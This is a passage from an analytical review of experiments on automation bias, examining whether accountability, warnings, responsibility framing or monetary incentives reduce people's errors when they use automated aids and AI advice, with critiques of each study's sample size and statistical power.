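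In a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they did not consider shutting down a healthy engine a sensible precaution, even though ignoring a real fire would be much worse.

### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, 67% remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

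These false memories make the questionnaire answers less puzzling. A pilot who believes she saw a high engine temperature as well as the warning thinks she followed her own rule. The remaining third remembered only the warning and shut down the engine anyway, so they did act against what they said they believed.

It isn't clear when the false memories formed. Pilots may have expected the other signs so strongly that they thought they saw them at the time. Or they may have shut down the engine on the warning alone and filled in the rest later, when someone asked them to explain. The second possibility resembles Tetlock's defensive bolstering, except that the pilots would have invented evidence without knowing it.

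In either case, asking a pilot what she checked is a poor way to find out. An honest pilot can convincingly describe a check she never made, and an interviewer without a recording of the flight will probably accept it. This is a problem for accountability as well as research, because accountability relies on people's explanations of what they did.

### Telling pilots they are accountable

The accountability manipulation had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Mosier and colleagues then compared pilots who reported having felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation with those who did not. The pilots who felt accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors. Since every pilot shut down the engine, the difference in errors must come from the events that the automation didn't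 announce.

The experimenters decided which pilots to make accountable, but the pilots' own reports, apparently made after the flights, determined which of them counted as feeling accountable. As in the 1996 comparison, conscientious people may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

The pilots' performance may also have shaped their answers about accountability. A pilot who noticed the wrong altitude and corrected it had just spent part of the flight supervising the automation, so she had good reason to say she felt accountable for how she used it. One who missed the error may not have thought about the automation at all.

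Skitka's students seem to provide an example of this. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −.44. Skitka interprets this as showing that students who considered the aid reliable made fewer errors, but it implies the opposite, because she measured perceived reliability by how often students thought the aid had failed. The most likely reason is that students who checked the gauges caught more of the aid's mistakes, so their checking shaped their opinion of the aid rather than the reverse.

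Another reason for caution is that Mosier and colleagues made the comparison post hoc, which usually means choosing it after seeing the data. If researchers compare careful and careless pilots on ten questions that are unrelated to each other or to errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. The link between felt accountability and checking is more plausible than a link with a random questionnaire item, and it may well be real, but it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

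### What a small experiment can detect

The experiment had only about 25 pilots, so its failure to find a significant effect tells us less than it might appear to.

Suppose 12 pilots were accountable and 13 were not. Even if accountability had no effect, the two groups' averages would differ a little by chance. The usual size of such a difference, its standard error, is √(1/12 + 1/13), or 0.40 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individual pilots vary. A difference has to be at least about 2.07 standard errors, or 0.83 standard deviations, to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

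An effect of exactly that size would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would make the observed difference too small. The true difference has to be nearly 1.2 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The student experiments give an idea of how large that is.

| True difference, in standard deviations | An effect of this size | Chance that 25 pilots would show it | Pilots needed for an 80% chance |
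|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | What psychologists usually call "medium" | 22% | 128 |
| 0.75 | Teaching students about automation bias, on commission errors | 43% | 58 |
| 1.2 | | About 80% | About 25 |
| 1.5 | Giving students an aid at all, on omission errors | 95% | About 16 |

The experiment could easily have detected an effect as large as the aid's, but it would probably have missed an effect as small as the training's, which was the most successful remedy in Skitka's experiment with crews.

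If every pilot had a 55% chance of missing each of the three unannounced events, the standard deviation would be √(3 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 0.86 events, so a difference of nearly 1.2 standard deviations would be about one event out of three. Accountability would have had to reduce the omission rate from something like 72% to 38% for the effect to be reasonably certain to show up. Some pilots are more careful than others, which increases the spread, so the reduction would have had to be even larger.

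The false fire warning is more informative, because every pilot shut down the engine. If accountability had led one pilot in five to leave it running, a group of 12 accountable pilots would have included at least one who did so 93% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against accountability greatly reducing this error, although it comes from a single event in a simulator.

The small sample also affects the result for felt accountability. With 25 pilots, a difference must be at least 0.83 standard deviations to be significant, and larger still if the groups are unequal. If the true difference between pilots who felt accountable and pilots who didn't was modest, the experiment's estimate must therefore be too high.

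### Why the pilots' results differed from the students'

In the experiment with 181 students, accountability for accuracy or for overall performance did reduce errors. A significant result among students and a non-significant one among pilots do not show that accountability affects the two groups differently. The student experiment had about 36 people in each group and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.67 standard deviations. The same effect among the pilots would have gone undetected more often than not, so sample size alone is enough to explain the gap in omission errors.

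Another explanation, which could also be true, is that pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. They work under a system of licences, checks and investigations, and in a research simulator they would naturally assume that someone is watching. The students in the control group, by contrast, had been told that nobody was recording their performance.

But if this were the whole explanation, nearly all the pilots should have reported feeling accountable, and some did not. A pilot might feel accountable for landing safely but not for double-checking a radio frequency. The pilots also missed more than half of the unannounced events despite whatever sense of accountability they brought with them, though they might have missed even more without it.

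The manipulation may also have been too weak. Accountability normally involves a reward or penalty, and a researcher can question pilots about their decisions but can't take away their licences. Comparing how accountable the two groups felt would show whether the manipulation worked. If they felt about equally accountable, we can learn little from the experiment about how feeling more accountable would affect pilots' errors.

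Even if the manipulation partly worked, its effect could easily have gone undetected. Suppose it raised the proportion of pilots who felt accountable from 40% to 60%, and feeling accountable prevented one missed event out of three. The accountable group would then have missed only 0.2 fewer events on average, a difference that would take nearly 600 pilots to detect reliably. The null result therefore does not rule out a substantial effect of feeling accountable, although it provides no evidence for one.

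The pilots' response to the fire warning needs a different explanation. All of them made the error, so accountability had plenty of room to reduce it, but it had no detectable effect. Pilots practise repeatedly for engine fires, and a well-rehearsed response may begin before a pilot has thought about what she would tell an interviewer. A wrong message about a gauge, in a game that a student learned that afternoon, is presumably easier to question.

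Pilots also have better reasons than students to believe their instruments. According to Aviation Today, pilots learn in training to trust their instruments, and modern training teaches them to trust the computer too. The article also suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt herself before she doubts the machine. If so, an accountable pilot who sees a fire warning but no other signs of fire might conclude that she has missed something, and making her more anxious about being wrong wouldn't necessarily help.

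Flying alone may have made the errors more likely, but it was probably not the main cause. In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Skitka mentions in her report, pilots flew in crews of two and automation bias was still a problem. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduced the errors.

### How to cite the experiment

The only benefit the pilot experiment found was a correlation with felt accountability, so it does not prove that accountability reduces automation bias, though later writers often cite it as proof.

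The mistake is easy to make because Mosier and colleagues put the null result in an "although" clause in their abstract and the correlation in the main clause. Someone summarising it briefly will naturally keep the main clause and shorten "reported an internalized perception of accountability" to "were accountable". That turns a description of careful pilots into a recommendation that managers make pilots accountable, though telling a pilot she is accountable doesn't ensure that she feels it.

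Other summaries leave out the pilots. Kupfer and colleagues summarize the flight simulations without mentioning that accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Readers planning to use an AI system with experienced staff would want to know both results, since their staff may have more in common with the pilots than with the students.

The experiment also doesn't prove that accountability is ineffective for professionals, because it was too small to rule out a useful effect on omission errors.

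The 1996 conference paper by Burdick and colleagues has probably added to the confusion, because its title refers to the effects of accountability but its result concerns how accountable participants felt. The same four researchers wrote it and the 1998 article, and one of its two samples may well have been the same pilots. If so, listing both papers as evidence that accountability works counts one correlation twice and leaves out the experimental result.

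## Later experiments with automated aids and AI advice

Few researchers built on the flight-simulator experiments. When Wilkins reviewed the literature for his 2019 thesis, he found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation, the student experiment of 2000 and one from 2017. Neither was the pilot experiment, which had a null result. More recent work has moved from cockpit alarms to AI systems that rate job applicants or suggest a diagnosis. The later experiments borrow the idea of the 2000 study, and sometimes its interview, but do not repeat its comparison of four goals.

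### An aid that is often wrong

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested 52 undergraduates on simulated combat identification, where a mistake can mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The students had help from an automated aid that was right 80% of the time for some of them and 60% for the others, and only some students were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

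This is the later experiment most similar to the 2000 study, since students again worked with a faulty aid while the experimenters counted their errors. Wilkins cites it as showing that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. But the main finding concerns identification errors as a whole, so it can't show which type became rarer.

The result does suggest how much the students relied on the aid. A student who follows the aid on every target is wrong 40% of the time with the poorer aid and 20% with the better one, while a student who ignores it makes the same number of errors with either. If a student follows the aid on a fraction *f* of the targets and judges the rest for herself, the expected gap in error rates between the two aids is 20*f* percentage points. A gap close to zero therefore suggests that accountable students mostly judged for themselves.

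That is an improvement only if the students were good at identifying targets without help. A student who can identify 90% of targets alone should ignore both aids. One who can identify 70% gains by ignoring the poorer aid, but makes ten more errors per hundred targets if she ignores the better one. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may improve identification, which is plausible when the aid is as poor as the 60% one.

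Checking an aid that bad is also unusually likely to turn up mistakes. A student who checks three pieces of its advice has a 78% chance of finding at least one mistake, and will probably keep checking. With an aid that is right 94% of the time, like the one in Skitka's simulator, the chance is only 17%. Accountability might therefore help people discover a bad aid quickly but help them less when the aid is nearly always right, as most aids in real use presumably are.

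The experiment was also small, with 13 students in each of the four groups if they were equal. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true difference of one standard deviation nearly a third of the time, so the gap among accountable students may have shrunk without disappearing.

### Sharing with a computer agent

Wilkins made people accountable in much the same way as the 2000 study but measured something different. Forty participants played a computer game in which they ran a hospital for 16 minutes, assigning doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients. They could lend staff to a second hospital run by a computer agent, which lent staff to them about as readily as they lent to it.

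Half the players read in the training slides that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others were told that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make this convincing. Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room, so the researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

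| Average per player | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by the player | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

All the differences except the one in total patients are statistically significant. Accountable players helped the agent but did worse themselves, and the two hospitals together did about equally well in both groups. So the prospect of an interview can change what people do even when nobody in authority is nearby, but here it didn't clearly improve the outcome.

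Wilkins takes the extra lending as a sign that accountable players were more engaged with the system as a whole. The players may instead have guessed that an expert would approve of sharing, which would be an example of Tetlock's acceptability heuristic. They also reported no more effort or mental demand than the other players, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were thinking harder.

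The agent gave no advice, so players had nothing to verify and couldn't make omission or commission errors. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether accountability reduces automation bias. It also has the same weakness as the 2000 study, which is that the control group had a special reason not to care about the results.

Wilkins tried to measure how accountable players felt by asking how prepared they were to justify their decisions. Accountable players averaged 5.55 on a seven-point scale and the others 5.95, a difference that was not significant. But players can feel prepared for questions without expecting any. Wilkins points out that players who believed no data existed may have felt confident because nothing could contradict their account.

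*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), a journal article, almost certainly reports the same data as Wilkins's thesis. It has the same number of participants, the same division into halves and the same pattern of results, and Erin Chiou chaired the thesis committee, so the two should count as one experiment. The article calls the agent an AI, but according to the thesis it shared resources by a tit-for-tat rule, so the agent has little in common with systems that give expert advice. León and colleagues also found that accountable players took longer to decide. These players may have been thinking more carefully or just hesitating, and in a timed game either would help explain why they treated fewer patients.

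### Choosing job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues recorded which pages people opened and for how long, so they could measure whether people checked the advice as well as whether they chose correctly. The 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, imagined that they worked in human resources. They had up to ten minutes per post to choose five of ten applicants for two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. They used a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

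The experimenters planted three mistakes for each post. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had too low a rating because the dashboard had not recognised the academic title "Magister". The first screen did not show these mistakes, so participants could find them only by opening an applicant's own pages.

All participants read a description of the dashboard, and a third read nothing else. Another third were also told that the ratings came from AI, that similar systems might make errors, and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. The remaining third read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, so participants had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the decision. At the end of their instructions, this group was told to expect questions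 about "the reasoning behind your selection decision".

The announcement made this group accountable as well as responsible, although Kupfer and colleagues called the condition responsibility. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its labels suggest for the view that responsibility fails where accountability would work.

| | Basic description | Warned of errors | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
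| Detail pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent beyond the first screen, first post | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds spent beyond the first screen, second post | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

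The responsible group did not differ significantly from the group with the basic description on any measure of checking or on the number of suitable applicants chosen. However, the estimates are very uncertain. The results are compatible with the instruction having either halved or doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first post. Kupfer and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations, but detecting a difference that small between two groups takes about 100 people in each, and they had about 30.

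Warning participants that similar systems make mistakes had a clearer effect on checking than telling them they were legally responsible. Warned participants opened significantly more detail pages on the first post, and on the second they spent more time reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Both groups had read that they should verify the ratings, so that instruction can't explain the difference.

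The warned group opened more pages than the others, but beyond the first screen they spent less time on the first post and no more time on the second. They may have searched more efficiently or skimmed.

They also chose no better, but everyone did well, so there was little room for improvement. Participants who opened more detail pages tended to choose a larger number of suitable applicants, with a correlation of .49 on the first post. Even if checking caused all of that relationship, the extra pages the warned group opened would have led them to choose only about 0.25 more suitable applicants on average, and the experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size. The warned group chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the basic group on the first post and 0.07 fewer on the second.

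Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons why accountability had so little effect. The first is that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This doesn't fit the study's own instructions very well, since participants were told they would be asked about their reasoning. The second, which follows Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

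A simpler explanation is that participants had little sense of an audience. The instructions said that they would answer questions, but not who would ask them or read the answers, whereas the students in the flight simulator expected an interview. Students who take part in experiments for course credit fill in questionnaires after nearly every one, so one more question about their reasoning is unlikely to worry them.

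Kupfer and colleagues found that the responsible group agreed more strongly than the basic group (3.50 compared with 2.64 out of 5) that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision under data protection law. Only the responsible group had read about that law, so its members could have agreed more readily just because they recognised the wording. The item also combined checking with feeling responsible, and the page records show no reliable increase in checking.

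A warning doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a medical theme, one of which asked people to classify samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. In the first phase of that experiment, people with AI assistance misclassified 32% of the samples the AI got wrong if they had received information about AI errors, and 35% if they hadn't. People working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. The gap between the two assisted groups was wider in the second phase, at 15% for the informed group and 24% for the other.

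### Physicians and a chatbot's diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) ran an experiment with 96 licensed physicians in China, who have more professional reason to care who is responsible than students choosing imaginary employees. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, they saw one from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with its rationale, and could revise their own if the two differed.

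Before starting, physicians in three of the four groups acknowledged a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. In one group the physician bore full responsibility, and in another physicians and developers shared it equally. The third group had what Liu and Wu call a dynamic arrangement, with reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The fourth was a control group, which received neither the statement nor the reminders.

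| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (95% interval −8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Knowing that they would bear full responsibility made no detectable difference to how accurately physicians diagnosed, though the interval is wide enough to include a gain or loss of almost one diagnosis in ten.

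Every physician had to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so nobody could use the AI as a substitute for reading the case. If accountability works mainly by making people look at the evidence, as the flight-simulator results suggest, it could improve little here. The experiment is a better test of whether physicians revise their diagnoses in the right cases.

The dynamic group apparently accepted the AI's advice more selectively than the equal group. The accuracy of first diagnoses did not differ significantly among the four groups, yet the dynamic group finished with 72% correct and the equal group with 50%. Physicians in both of these groups agreed with the AI more often and revised more diagnoses than those in the other two, so the reminders didn't work by making physicians more suspicious of the AI.

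Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right on the ten cases or how often physicians followed it when it was wrong. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from fewer commission errors and how much from accepting good advice more often.

The groups also differed in confidence. Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence and whether she was right. If this was calculated for each case, the dynamic group's average of 0.04 would mean that its physicians were nearly certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in every wrong one. The figures make more sense as the gap between average confidence and the share of correct diagnoses. If so, physicians in the equal group were right half the time but about 88% confident, while those in the dynamic group were right 72% of the time and about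 76% confident.

Reminding physicians of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI takes little effort, and the reminder comes when it might change a decision. Skitka's on-screen "Verify" prompt appeared with every directive and had no effect. But no group in the physicians' experiment saw a neutral prompt when they disagreed with the AI, such as a request to read the case again, and such a prompt might have worked equally well. The physicians also did not expect to explain anything to anyone, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

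The effect also calls for some caution because it is large for a difference in how a few messages describe responsibility. The dynamic and equal groups differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly as large as the effect that having an aid at all had on students' omission errors in Skitka's simulator.

The groups are also surprisingly equal in size. Nine of the 105 physicians who enrolled failed attention checks, which left exactly 24 in each group. Liu and Wu say that the online platform used simple randomisation, which would divide 96 people this evenly only about once in 900 attempts. Perhaps the platform kept recruiting until every group was full. That wouldn't necessarily bias the results, but it isn't the procedure they describe. A larger study should repeat the comparison before hospitals act on it.

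### Explanations and who seems responsible

The way an AI presents its advice might also make people feel less responsible. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People made a first judgment, saw the AI's judgment and then made a final decision. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had contributed to the AI's answer.

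The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, which made its advice no better than a coin toss. Over twelve cars, people switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times, and from a wrong judgment to the AI's correct one 0.6 times. The first kind of switch is a strict form of commission error, because the person had already found the right answer.

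In a questionnaire after the task, people rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also held it more responsible, and those who held it more responsible gave up correct judgments more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility towards an AI and so increase over-reliance.

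The random assignment supports only the first step of this argument. Seeing an explanation correlated at .10 with holding the AI responsible and at .105 with giving up correct judgments. Neither correlation was significant, since with 200 people a correlation has to reach about .14. People who saw explanations gave up roughly 0.3 more correct judgments over the twelve cars, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in seven.

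The evidence for the later steps is correlational. As with Skitka's questionnaire, people may have held the AI responsible because they had just followed it, rather than the reverse.

Transparency also had a benefit in the researchers' model, where people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer correct judgments than others who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible. With all the model's paths combined, the explanations would have increased the number of correct judgments each person gave up by less than 0.1 over the whole task. That is a weak reason to withhold explanations, though it suggests that they don't replace checking.

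Nobody in this experiment was accountable to anyone. Matschak and colleagues propose displaying a reminder that the final decision rests with the user and requiring people to justify changing their first judgment, but they tested neither. Under the second proposal, people would have to give a reason only when they move towards the AI's answer, which could discourage them from accepting good advice as well as bad. This effect might be small if the explanation on the screen gives them a ready-made justification.

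### Experiments with results to come

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two larger experiments, which are due to run until December 2027. In each, about 400 participants will forecast product demand, and most will get advice from an AI tool. In the first experiment, some participants will learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is responsible. The researchers will also vary what participants know about the AI's development and reliability, to separate the effect of accountability from that of trust.

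Their main measure is the weight people give to advice:

weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

If someone first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 110, the weight she gives the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. A lower weight among accountable people would be an improvement only if they had been giving the AI too much weight before, so Dharanikota and Ilango also measure how accurate the forecasts are. With about 160 people on each side of the accountability comparison, they could reliably detect a difference of a little over 0.3 standard deviations. With groups the size of those in the hiring experiment, the difference would have to be more than twice as large.

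The second experiment will divide accountability into bearing the blame, having one's performance monitored and being able to challenge the AI's output. None of these requires people to give their reasons, as the interview in the 2000 experiment did. Even if none of the three improves forecasts, an interview still might.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describe an experiment on people's tendency to follow an algorithm mainly when its advice matches their stereotypes. They randomly make some people accountable before the decision, but their conference abstract gives no results. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, study business decisions with different levels of accountability, such as those about running a firm and those about reporting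 to outsiders.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments on AI advice barely test omission errors. In each of them, the AI gives a rating or an answer for every case, so participants can follow a bad answer but never face anything like a gauge that turns red without a message from the aid. The nearest equivalent is the applicant whose title the hiring dashboard failed to recognise. Participants would miss this applicant if they looked only at people with high ratings. Kupfer and colleagues counted this applicant in the same score as the two overrated applicants.

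The 2000 experiment therefore remains the main evidence for the prediction that accountability will keep people watching for problems an aid has missed. None of the later experiments compared accountability with paying people more for accuracy.

The table lists the experiments that made some people accountable or responsible and others not.

| Experiment | Who | For what, and to whom | Commission errors | Omission errors |
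|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) | About 25 airline pilots | A simulated flight, to the experimenters | No effect: every pilot shut down the engine | No significant effect |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) | 181 students | Overall performance or accuracy, to an interviewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| The same experiment | The same students | Speed or tracking, to an interviewer | No reduction | No reduction |
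| Shah and Bliss | 52 students | Identifying targets | No extra errors with the poorer aid (both types together) | Same count |
| Wilkins; León and colleagues | 40 participants | Strategies in a game, to an expert | None possible | None possible |
| Kupfer and colleagues | 93 people, mostly students | Reasons for choosing applicants, to an unnamed questioner | No significant change in correct choices | No separate count |
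| Liu and Wu, full responsibility | 96 physicians in four groups | Diagnoses, with no audience | No change in overall accuracy | No separate count |
| Liu and Wu, dynamic responsibility | The same 96 physicians | Diagnoses that differ from the AI's, with no audience | Higher overall accuracy | No separate count |

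## Is it accountability, or only more effort?

The accountable students in the 2000 flight-simulator experiment had a goal and also expected to be interviewed. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) objected that the goal alone could explain the reduction in errors. They cited the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who found that people work harder when they have a specific goal, whether or not anyone questions them afterwards.

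If this is right, an employer could skip the interviews and get the same improvement by telling staff to concentrate on catching the aid's mistakes.

Students who had to answer for speed or tracking checked the aid less than the control group did, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection, that accountable students just tried harder. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, distinguish how hard and how long people work from what they work on, which they call the direction of effort. A goal can change the direction of effort without any interview, and this version of the objection fits the speed and tracking groups very well.

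The goal-setting explanation fits the group accountable for overall performance less well. Locke and Latham mostly compared specific, difficult goals with vague ones such as "do your best", and doing well overall is a vague goal. This group still checked more than the control students, but the control students believed that nobody was recording their performance, and even a vague goal probably motivates people more than that.

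### Separating the goal from the interview

A better experiment would have four groups. Two would have the goal of catching the aid's mistakes, and two would have no particular goal. In each pair, one group would expect an interview and the other would not. The experimenters would tell everyone that they were recording performance, so that no group had a special reason to make less effort.

The most important comparison is between the two groups with the goal, only one of which expects an interview. If both check equally often, Parasuraman and Manzey are right and the interview adds nothing. If the group that expects an interview checks more, accountability has an effect of its own. The interview might also work by making people take the goal seriously, in which case it would help the students who have a goal and do little for the others.

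One difficulty is that people who expect an interview about accuracy will infer that accuracy matters. The students with an interview but no goal would therefore have to expect general questions about the task, and some would guess what they would be asked.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups with the goal would take about 128 people. Showing that the interview helps people with a goal half a standard deviation more than it helps people without one would take about 500 people across the four groups. The 2000 experiment had 181 people in five groups.

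### Paying people to be right

Experimenters can also raise motivation with money. Like accountability, a bonus for correct answers rewards or penalizes performance, but participants don't have to explain their answers and have no audience to impress.

Money can make people more attentive. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 studies that varied how much people earned for good performance. In one, by Kahneman and Peavler, people learned pairs of numbers and nouns. They remembered 55% of the nouns worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent, and their pupils widened slightly more for the five-cent nouns, which is a physical sign of effort. Camerer and Hogarth also cite a larger review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that pay often improves performance when people are detecting things, such as typing errors.

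Watching for a gauge to turn red is a similar task, so paying students for each event they caught would probably reduce omission errors. Across the 74 studies, though, the most common result was that pay did not change average performance.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested how money affects people's use of an AI aid. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. People answered, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half.

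Forty people expected fixed pay, and another 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for every mistake. Each mistake was to cost 80 cents from a $2 bonus on eight of the reviews, and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on the other eight. In the end, Haduong and Smith paid everyone the same.

They report in their abstract that people correctly discounted wrong advice more often in high-stakes reviews than in low-stakes ones. When the AI was wrong, people facing high stakes were no better at keeping a correct answer than people on fixed pay, while those facing low stakes were significantly worse. People may have taken less care on the low-stakes reviews rather than more care on the high-stakes ones.

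The one benefit of high stakes over fixed pay was that people whose first answer was wrong were more likely to switch when the AI was right. But the effect was tiny, at 0.023 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every result in one group beats every result in the other). With 85 people, an effect that small could not be significant if each person counted once, so the test must have treated every decision as a separate observation. This overstates the evidence, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

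Final answers were no more accurate when the stakes were high, either. People got 48% right whether they faced high stakes or received fixed pay. They spent an average of 69 seconds considering the advice when stakes were high and 63 seconds when stakes were low, but the times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 76 other people did the same task, but with an explanation that highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. High stakes no longer significantly affected how often people accepted right advice, and people facing low stakes were again worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay.

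These experiments are therefore weak evidence that motivation alone improves the use of AI advice. They are also a hard test of that idea, because people could check the AI only against their own reading of the review, which was about as accurate as chance.

### When trying harder makes people worse

Older experiments suggest that pressure can even reduce the benefit of an aid. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, had auditors predict companies' bond ratings from three measures of financial performance. Some also had a decision aid that scored each bond. Some could win a prize, worth about $120 in 1997 dollars, for finishing in the top two of 51 people. Camerer and Hogarth report the results.

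| Average number of correct ratings | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

Without the aid, auditors competing for the prize rated almost one more bond correctly than auditors with no prize to win. With the aid, they did slightly worse than the others. The aid increased the number of correct ratings by 1.74 among auditors with no prize to win, but by only 0.46 among those competing for one.

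The fall from 6.38 to 6.04 is not convincing by itself, because even with 51 people in each group, a difference of that size would occur by chance nearly three times in ten. The contrast between the two rows is stronger evidence. With 25 people in each group, one that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. So the evidence that the prize stopped helping once auditors had the aid is better than the evidence that it did any harm.

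Ashton also tested a form of accountability by having some auditors justify their ratings in writing. Without the aid, these auditors got 5.31 right, and those who received feedback got 5.55. Written justification helped, but no more than money did, as we would expect if both simply made people work harder. Camerer and Hogarth give figures for auditors with the aid only for the prize, although Ashton's subtitle describes the effects of all three pressures (the prize, feedback and justification) as paradoxical.

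Pressure may have backfired because auditors tried to do better than the aid. If everyone follows the same aid, everyone gets the same score. Among auditors with the aid, the prize nearly doubled the variance of the scores, from 1.85 to 3.35, which suggests that more of them departed from its advice.

They also had a good reason to do so, because only two people could win and anyone who copied the aid would tie with everyone else who copied it. To finish ahead, an auditor had to be right where the aid was wrong, and trying may have been worthwhile even if it lowered her expected score. A bonus for each correct answer wouldn't have created this incentive.

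Arkes, Dawes and Christensen did use an ordinary bonus in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986), and performance still fell. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which had won honours. The experimenters gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Camerer and Hogarth report the results inconsistently. Their text gives 66% correct for unpaid participants and 63% for those paid ten cents per correct answer, while their table gives 70% and 64%, with 66% for those competing for a prize. In both versions, paid participants made about one fewer correct prediction in 20, and they used the formula less.

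A few departures from the formula are enough to do this much damage. If someone follows it for 17 students and reverses its predictions for three others picked at random, she can expect 17 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 12.8 correct predictions, or 64%. The departures are tempting because she knows the formula will be wrong about six times, and a motivated person will want to work out when. If she receives feedback, each failure may also look like a reason to try something else.

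Trying to improve on the formula could not work in this task. *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experimenters had simulated the data so that everything outside the formula was random. Participants had been warned, but they could not have known this.

Knowing more about the subject can make the temptation stronger. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes another task from the 1986 paper, in which people picked which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years. They knew that choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who did well on a baseball quiz followed this rule less often, felt more confident and got fewer answers right than people who did badly on it.

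Sieck and Arkes then tested whether overconfidence makes people neglect an aid. Participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom consulted it and were less accurate than it was. Telling them the right answer after each case didn't reduce their overconfidence. Stronger feedback, which compared their confidence with their accuracy, did reduce it, and they then used the equation more and made better judgments. An interview or a bonus doesn't give people this feedback.

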